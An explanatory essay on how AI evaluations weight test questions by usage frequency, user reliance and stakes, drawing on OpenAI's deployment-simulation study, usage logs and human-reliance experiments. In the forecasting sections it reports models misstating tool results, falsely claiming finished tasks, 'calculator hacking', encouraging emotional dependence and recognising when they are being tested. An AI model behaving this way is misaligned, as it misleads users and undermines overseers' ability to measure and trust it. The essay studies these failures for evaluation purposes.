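# Weighting AI evaluations by where users actually rely on outputs

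## How the choice of test questions decides an AI system's score

An AI evaluation is an exam for a computer system. Its builders collect questions or tasks, run the system on them, mark each answer right or wrong, and report the average. A question set that many developers share to compare their systems is called a benchmark. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people ask about everything from birthday messages to drug doses. No test can include every request users might make, so the reported score is an average over only the ones its builders chose.

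Statisticians often treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its advice on margins of error on that assumption. The margin then shows how much the score might change with another draw from the same population, but not whether that population was the right one. Many builders also don't draw questions at random. According to the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 27.0% of the benchmarks it covered relied on convenience sampling (using questions that were readily available), while 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling (dividing the questions into groups and drawing from each). In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) criticize figures such as an "11% hallucination rate", a hallucination being a falsehood that a model presents as fact, which rarely come with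 an explanation of what the percentage is measured over or which users it applies to.

### A score is a weighted average

Sort the test questions into kinds, such as writing, code and medicine. Let e be the error rate on one kind, meaning the share of those questions that the system gets wrong, and let w be the weight of that kind in the test. Then

overall error rate = Σ w·e

where Σ means "add up over all the kinds" and the weights sum to 1. (Accuracy, the more common headline figure, is 1 minus this.)

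If 600 of a test's 1,000 questions concern history, history has a weight of 0.6 in the score, whether or not the test's builders intended it. Most builders would say that they use no weights, since every question counts the same. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that a plain average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with combining the scores of several benchmarks, has an even plainer example, in which a benchmark listed twice counts double although every entry has equal weight.

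The choice of test questions can change an AI system's score substantially. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites the scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions: 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. The same model would score about 73% on an even mix of the two sets, and about 87% if nine in ten questions came from the first set.

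Some test designers publish their weights, which lets readers dispute them. *HALF* (2025), a scheme for testing the fairness of language models, sorts areas of use by how severely a failure could harm people, and weights the severe, moderate and mild ones 3:2:1.

### From errors to expected harm

An obvious candidate for the weights is query frequency, f, the share of all use that a given kind of request makes up. In software engineering, an operational profile lists the things users do with a system and the probability of each. Zhao writes the probability of failure as a sum over possible requests, each weighted by its frequency in the operational profile. When the requests are grouped into kinds, that sum becomes Σ f·e, where e is the error rate for each kind. This is the chance that a user's next request gets a wrong answer.

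A wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, and the damage then depends on what that person was doing. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast a slip in a practice algebra problem, which a student can usually correct with little harm, with a wrong medication dose, which may cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment. Wang (2026) similarly objects in *ERRORQUAKE* that a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each add one to the error count.

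Two more quantities bring this in. The reliance rate on errors, r, is the probability that a user acts on a wrong output without catching it. The stakes, s, are the size of the harm if the user does act on it. Multiply all four together for each kind of request, add up, and the result is

expected harm per query = Σ f·e·r·s

The product has four factors: how often people make a request, how often the system gets it wrong, how often the user then acts on the wrong answer, and how much harm that causes.

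*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the older engineering definition of risk, severity times likelihood, to work one such calculation through to a sum of money. It starts with a model's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark's copyright-related prompts. It multiplies this by the roughly 1% of real queries that look like attempts to get round a model's safeguards, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to litigation, about 3.6 million queries a year, and about $31,600 in damages per case. The result is something like $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, which the paper offers only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. The litigation rate plays the same role as r in the formula above, because most wrong outputs never lead to harm and the estimate has to account for the fraction that do.

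### Reliance is not the same as trust

The quantity r measures reliance, which researchers who study people working with machines distinguish from trust. Trust is a user's attitude or expectation toward the system. A user relies on the system by adopting an output, acting on it, or handing over the whole job. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it.

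Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it constantly because it was private and always available. One student called it terrible at maths but also the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, but they do show that people don't always rely most on the source they trust most.

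In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as accepting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever they think of AI in general. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people can also rely on a system because it saves time or reduces their workload, so trust and reliance need not rise and fall together.

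So trust has no letter of its own in the formula. It matters exactly as far as it changes r. The amount of use is separate again: a person who sends hundreds of requests a week adds to f, while a person who takes the answers on faith adds to r, and these may or may not be the same people. Nor does r count acting on correct answers, which is the whole point of having the system. (Of the four quantities r is probably the most awkward to observe, since conversation records, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, leave users' later decisions largely out of sight.)

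### Two models and three uses

In an invented example, people use a chatbot for everyday writing, code, and medication doses. A company can release only one of two candidate models, A and B. One unit of stakes equals the harm from acting on one bad piece of everyday writing.

| Use | Frequency f | Reliance rate on errors r | Stakes s | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
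| Everyday writing | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1 | 4% | 5% |
| Code | 0.09 | 0.5 | 10 | 6% | 6% |
| Medication doses | 0.01 | 0.6 | 200 | 10% | 4% |

Model A is slightly better at writing, B is much better at doses, and they tie on code. Now suppose 10,000 requests come in.

| Use | Requests | Errors, A | Errors, B | Errors users act on, A | Errors users act on, B | Harm, A | Harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
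| Everyday writing | 9,000 | 360 | 450 | 72 | 90 | 72 | 90 |
| Code | 900 | 54 | 54 | 27 | 27 | 270 | 270 |
| Medication doses | 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2.4 | 1,200 | 480 |
| Total | 10,000 | 424 | 508 | 105 | 119.4 | 1,542 | 840 |

Model A has the lower error rate when requests are weighted by frequency, getting 4.24% wrong against 5.08% for model B. But model B causes much less expected harm, at 0.084 units per query against 0.154 for model A. Questions about doses make up 1% of requests but account for more than three quarters of the harm from model A.

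A third option is to weight the three uses equally, as happens when a test builder writes the same number of questions for each. Model A then has an error rate of 6.7% and B has 5.0%. B wins again, this time because of the builder's arbitrary choice to split the questions evenly.

Weighting errors by reliance alone leaves A ahead, because users act on 105 of A's errors and about 119 of B's. B overtakes A only when the errors are also weighted by harm. With the reliance rates in the table, this happens as soon as a dose error is more than 5 times as harmful as a writing error, which is far below 200. The difference in reliance makes the ranking much easier to reverse, since the break-even point would be 15 times if users acted on every error in every use.

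The example simplifies by giving both models the same r. A model whose mistakes look more convincing would have a higher r, so two models with identical error rates could do quite different amounts of harm.

### What the two sides want

A strong argument for testing questions in the proportions in which users ask them is that the test's error rate then estimates the error rate users will encounter. Anyone with access to the traffic can check this estimate after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method of this kind, in which testers take recent real conversations, remove the old model's reply, have the new model write its own, and count the failures.

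Zhao compares the difference in purpose to that between a driving lesson and a driving test. The instructor keeps returning to difficult manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while the examiner follows a set protocol, meant to resemble real driving, to decide whether the candidate is fit for the road. A test full of hard or dangerous cases may find many faults without showing how often the system fails in normal use. Another worry is who sets the weights. Frequencies can be counted, but someone has to decide how many clumsy emails equal one wrong dose, and in the example above that number determines which system scores higher.

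People who want tests concentrated where users depend on the answer reply that predicting the average is the wrong goal, because an average that consists mostly of harmless requests can improve while performance on the dangerous ones gets worse. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity. A test that follows usage frequencies can also contain too few dangerous questions to compare models on them. With the frequencies in the example, a 1,000-question test would contain ten dose questions, of which model A would get about one wrong and model B 0.4 on average. OpenAI concedes a version of this point, saying that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it keeps its targeted tests for rare and severe failures.

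Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, who build test sets for a living, want a set that looks like real use and has enough high-risk prompts to support a finding. Their paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), describes these two goals as "in genuine tension". Importance sampling can avoid part of this tension by letting a tester draw dose questions more often than users ask them and then correct the estimate. How many questions each use should get is therefore a separate decision from how much each use should count in the score. People really disagree about the second decision.

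The choice of score would change what a developer works on next. Suppose the company already has model A. A team working to the frequency score should improve everyday writing, because cutting the error rate there from 4% to 3% takes 0.9 percentage points off the total, while eliminating dose errors entirely takes off 0.1. A team working to expected harm should improve doses, because halving that error rate removes 0.06 units of harm per query, over thirty times what the writing improvement would remove. The second team could also reduce harm without making the model more accurate. A screen that made users check a dose against the label, and so halved r, would do as much good as halving the dose errors, but it wouldn't change the frequency score. Haupt and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general have this effect, since the choice and weighting of items steer what AI companies invest in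 next.

The two scores don't always conflict. They rank models the same way if r × s is the same for every use, because the weights then depend only on frequency. They also agree if one model has the lower error rate in every use, because that model then scores better under any sensible weights. Neither condition holds in the invented example, because r × s varies by a factor of 600, from 0.2 for writing to 120 for doses, and the two models have opposite strengths. How often real uses and models differ in these ways is an empirical question, as is whether anyone can estimate r and s well enough to act on them.

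## Drawing tests from ordinary use

Of the four factors in expected harm, frequency is the easiest to measure. AI companies keep logs of what users asked and what the system answered. Once a company has removed identifying details, an AI model can sort millions of these requests by type. Several companies now publish the share of requests in each category. These shares differ considerably between logs, largely because the logs cover different products and count different things.

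### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's consumer chatbot by topic. By July 2025, when their data end, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming only a small share. Use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Tutoring accounted for roughly 10% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing were still the top three topics in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), although messages about images and other media had grown to 7.8%.

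Programming is far more prominent on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that programming grew from about 11% of the text processed there in early 2025 to over 50% late that year. The 11% figure is probably less reliable, because consistent topic labels began only in May 2025. Among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about 52% of the text was roleplay.

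These OpenRouter shares count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 tokens of input. If every coding request used 20,000 tokens and every other request used 2,000, coding would account for half the tokens even if it made up only one request in eleven. A test builder who copied the token shares would then give coding a far larger share of the test than it has of users' requests.

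In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. No small set of tasks dominates. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in the January edition, and The Decoder reported that this share fell to 19% in the February data.

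OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026 and comes with a warning that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. The three logs cover the following:

| Usage log | Products and users covered | Left out | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Accounts that individuals manage (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) | Company and education accounts; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Messages or conversations |
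| OpenRouter | Developers and others who send requests through this one service; topics come from about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agreed to share them for a discount | Everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, or runs a model on their own machine | Tokens |
| Claude | Claude's chat and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks; Anthropic analyses its coding agent, Claude Code, and requests from other software separately | Other companies' products | Conversations |

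How often people use AI for each kind of task varies by product, so a test of ordinary use should draw on the log of the product being tested. A test based on the ChatGPT log would contain few programming problems, while one based on the OpenRouter log would consist almost entirely of programming and roleplay.

A large share of use also does not mean that users consider an activity important. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis took up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a November 2026 study of research use. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above it in importance to their results.

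### What popular benchmarks miss

Most well-known benchmarks are not based on any of these logs. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used more than four million Claude.ai prompts that Anthropic had matched to a US government list of job tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks covered just over half of all use, and the top 500 just under 80%. Miller and Tang sorted the top 100 by hand into six capabilities. Weighted by use, technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of these tasks and reviewing work to 58.9%, with many tasks needing both.

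They then collected the benchmarks that leading AI developers report and assigned each one to the capability it tests most directly. As of May 2025, they found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work, such as checking a report for tone and clarity. Reviewing work was relevant to more than half of common use, so leaving it untested amounts to giving it a weight of zero in the weighted average. They also found no widely adopted benchmark for data structuring, such as converting a reference list to another citation style, but that was relevant to only 4.0% of use.

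The gap is probably smaller than that. Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, but they list SWE-bench, which asks models to resolve reported problems in real software, only under technical assistance. Listing it under both would give reviewing work some coverage, at least for code. Their comparison is also a year and a half old and relies on one company's log. The complaint is stronger for feedback on prose, which is hard to score automatically. Even there, a missing benchmark shows only that nobody was measuring the error rate, which may be high or low.

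### Replaying real conversations

A test builder can avoid sorting requests into kinds altogether by replaying the traffic itself. OpenAI's method for doing so, which it calls Deployment Simulation, is the most thoroughly checked attempt to draw a test from ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, lay it out in five steps:

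1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to that message and discard whatever followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of failure, then count. If 30 replies out of 200,000 fail, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
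5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

A uniform draw from eligible messages weights each kind of request by how often it occurs. If 9% of eligible messages concern code, about 9% of the sample will too, so the share of failed replies estimates Σ f·e without anyone choosing the kinds of request or their weights. People who write more messages count for more. The result is the prevalence of each failure, meaning how often it occurs in use.

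Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern content the model shouldn't produce, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models in the series, did the grading.

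The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the fairest test of the method because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The team registered a first set on March 6, improved the pipeline after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on April 20, so the forecasts weren't strictly made before release. No one on the team inspected the outcomes until April 21. The results for the earlier models are retrospective.

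They compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which were real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous release.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation clearly beat the hard prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The two methods could be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. Over all 27 cases the results were closer, with the simulation right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

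Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test couldn't detect a change. Other misses were more misleading. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts rounded to 0.0%, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

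Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 combinations of failure type and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. By the same measure, the simulation scores about 0.88 on the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, and reusing the GPT-5.2 rates unchanged scores about 0.87.

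Their own test points the same way. The simulation came closer than the previous release's rates for 11 of the 20 failures, but it was no better on average. Six of the rates for GPT-5.4 show why, given here per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
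| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have predicted from the old rates. But it also forecast that made-up facts would become half as common, and they became more common. Among the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer than the old rates for 8. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, so how far to trust a forecast depends on the overall comparison.

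The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, which should reproduce the real rates if the simulation is faithful. Without that source of error, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they ran the model, and say they have since fixed it.

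### Whether models notice the test

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will get a better score than it deserves. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether a conversation came from a test or from ordinary use, it classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised these from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

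A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. They appeared in 62% of cases in a group of evaluations that tempts models to scheme, and in 76% of cases in a group that tempts them to cheat.

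However, this advantage comes from using real conversations, not from keeping their natural proportions. A tester could take only medical questions from the same logs, and they would presumably be just as convincing to the model. OpenAI notes that many of its targeted tests already draw on real traffic and don't have the problem.

### A public substitute for private logs

Only the developer can replay its own logs, so outsiders need another source of real conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat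 forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years out of date. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider version with five models and also looked at where the forecasts went wrong. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure connected with agentic work, in which the model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. (This seems inconsistent with the average error factor of 3.6 that they give for all misleading behaviour, so the two figures presumably use different averages, one of which is dominated by a few very large errors.) The shortness of the sampled conversations explains this weakness. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted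 of a single greeting.

WildChat may suit some companies' products better than others. Three outside research groups tested their questions on it before studying Claude's logs, and Anthropic (2026) found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Unlike Claude's traffic, WildChat leans towards casual and creative use.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers by how often an AI judge found any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke behaviour such as deception and sabotage. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If everyday prompts and extreme scenarios rank models in the same order, a tester who only wants to know which model is safer may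 not need the extreme scenarios. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, mundane failures, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about rare, serious ones.

### Why this favours testing by frequency

These results are probably the best evidence that tests should follow use. OpenAI could check its forecasts against real traffic, and so found that its forecast for calculator hacking was far off. A failure rate of 7.7% on a set of hard prompts can't be checked this way until someone works out how hard prompts relate to ordinary ones, and for non-violent wrongdoing that relationship stopped holding with the release of GPT-5.4.

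The uniform sample and the hard prompts both came from real requests, but the uniform sample, which OpenAI had not selected for difficulty, better showed which way the rates were moving. A score weighted by stakes would be harder to check, because nobody can look up the true amount of harm afterwards as a developer can look up a failure rate.

Sampling from use can also turn up failures that nobody thought to test for. A test writer probably wouldn't have thought of calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it when they ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic. They treat this as limited evidence, since it is one case and the behaviour was fairly common. Still, enlarging a sample takes mainly computing time, whereas somebody has to imagine a failure before building a test for it by hand.

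In the Anthropic pilot, a group at Stanford University found that people delegated consequential tasks, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the Claude conversations it studied. A sample drawn by frequency from similar traffic would contain many requests where mistakes matter, even if it contained few of the most dangerous ones.

### What the sample leaves out

The clearest gap in tests drawn from ordinary use is rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, an example given by Williams and colleagues, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of containing a case. The audit that looked for unknown kinds of failure in GPT-5.4's real traffic could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000, compared with OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages for known kinds. Even the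 audit's weaker limit holds only if it never overlooks a type that appears ten times or more.

Failures that are rare in a sample can still happen many times a day. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure in the title of the United Nations University page, a failure that struck once in 10 million messages would happen 250 times a day. One at OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 would happen 12,500 times. Enlarging a uniform sample is an inefficient way to find these failures. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling instead, but they haven't yet built it into the method.

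The main study also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, temporary chats, employees' conversations and the API (which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model). It left out conversations with a file attached, for technical reasons, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore describe consumer chat without attachments.

The omitted users may rely on the answers more. Someone who attaches a contract or a set of test results may well be about to act on the reply, and software that calls a model through the API may pass the output on without a person reading it. Anthropic's figures for its own products are consistent with this. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chat and Cowork products on a five-point scale of freedom to make decisions. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took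 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

But that inference could be wrong. People who hand over a whole task may still reject a faulty result. Programmers can run the code before they use it, and a company may have someone check a document before it goes out. None of these studies measured r in both the included and the omitted traffic.

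OpenAI did try the method on one of the missing areas, using roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The new model can't be run on live systems in these tests, because it might do the damage they are meant to predict, so the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that agentic work can be tested in the same way, though OpenAI's engineers are hardly typical of the people who use coding agents.

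Even within the included traffic, the 20 categories leave out most ordinary mistakes. A reply counts as presenting made-up facts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. No category is designed to catch an honest mistake about a medication dose. OpenAI points out that the method could track any property of the replies, so leaving these mistakes out is a choice that a later study could change.

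The graders also record only that a failure occurred, not how much the user relied on the output or what was at stake. As a result, calculator hacking (35.2 per 100,000) and encouraging emotional dependence (32.1) look like problems of about the same size in the figures for GPT-5.4. Developers could add stakes afterwards by giving each kind of failure a severity. Reliance is harder to add, because the simulation discards everything the user wrote after the sampled message, and the user never saw the new reply and so could not act on it.

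## Measuring how far users rely on an output

To estimate r, a researcher has to show people wrong answers and record what they do next. Replayed traffic can't capture those reactions, so most evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which people answer questions with an AI's help.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists developed this design, the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of it.

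The user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight cases. The traditional definitions ignore the first answer. Overreliance means ending up wrong after wrong advice, underreliance means ending up wrong after right advice, and every other case is appropriate reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the four cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They argue that when the AI confirms what someone already thought, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

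The table applies both sets of names to two invented users, Ana and Ben, who each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, and Ana and Ben are each right on 60 before they see its advice.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional name | Schemmer and colleagues' name | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 50 | 50 |
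| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 18 | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 6 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 0 | 0 |
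| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | 10 | 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four cases into two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out term by term:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

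Ana's relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.60, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, also 0.60. Ben scores 22/30, or 0.73, and 10/10, or 1.

Keeping the ratios separate matters because a change to the system can improve one and worsen the other, which a single score could hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. People seem to have accepted more of both the good and the bad advice, although the ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ.

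Neither ratio equals r. Ana ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 14 of the 20 questions it got wrong, so her r is 0.70. Subtracting her relative self-reliance from 1 would give only 0.40, because that ratio leaves out the ten questions on which her first answer was also wrong. Ben never gives up a right answer for a wrong one, but his r is still 0.50.

Which count to use depends on the purpose. The traditional count of overreliance is more useful for filling in r, because expected harm, as defined earlier, includes every wrong output that someone acts on, and so includes all 14 of Ana's cases. An evaluator who wanted only the harm that the AI added might count just four, since Ana was already wrong on the other ten. Four may be too few, though, because the AI's agreement on those ten could have stopped her from looking further.

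In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they followed the advice whenever they didn't override it, r was about 0.6 for that task.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a user's final answer matches the AI's. Ana and Ben both match it on 82 of 100 questions. But Ben gets 82 questions right and Ana only 74, and Ana acts on 14 of the AI's wrong answers while Ben acts on 10. Most of the agreement isn't reliance, because on 60 of those 82 questions each of them had given the same answer as the AI before seeing the AI's.

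A common alternative is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It excludes the coincidences but still gives the two users the same score, 55%, because both switch in 22 of 40 disagreements. Raees and Papangelis found each of these measures in eight of their 22 studies. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong advice

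Ana and Ben follow the AI equally often, but Ben is better at choosing when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure that difference. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is 55% for both users. It then compares the person's score with the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve using the same information.

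With one point per right answer, Ana's case works out as follows:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always ignoring it. Always following the AI scores 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the questions contain enough clues to show who is right in every disagreement, R is 90, because Ana and the AI are both wrong on only ten questions. Reaching it means following the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, or 75%.
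- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as Ana does. If all 22 of her switches had been to right answers, she would have scored 82.
- Her actual score, B, is 74.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ = R − R₀, is 10 points, and Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (90 − 82) / 10 = 0.8

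discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (82 − 74) / 10 = 0.8

Ana loses eight points by following the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and another eight by following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). Ben has the same reliance loss but no discrimination loss.

By the traditional count, Ana overrelied 14 times, but by Guo and colleagues' definition she underrelies, because her reliance rate of 55% is below the ideal 75%. A warning to be more sceptical might lower her r but also lead her to reject more good advice. Helping her recognise errors would lower her r without that side effect.

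However, R depends on how recognisable the AI's errors are. If no one could spot a pattern in them, the ideal policy is to follow the AI every time. R then falls to 80, Δ is zero, and the two losses have no meaning. In real experiments, researchers have to estimate R from the data, so the split is only as accurate as that estimate.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even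 an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using their judgment.

This is a reason for evaluators not to report r alone. A chatbot that everyone ignored would have an r of zero and cause no expected harm, but it would also be useless. Reporting relative AI reliance alongside r would make that visible.

### How an AI's manner changes reliance

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 participants to test how an AI's manner and the setting affect how much people rely on it. They varied whether the AI opened with a polite phrase such as "I'm happy to help!", how it had behaved in earlier exchanges, and the subject of the question. They report that polite openings made the AI seem more competent and that people in turn relied on it 30% more. Reliance was also 10% higher on questions involving calculation.

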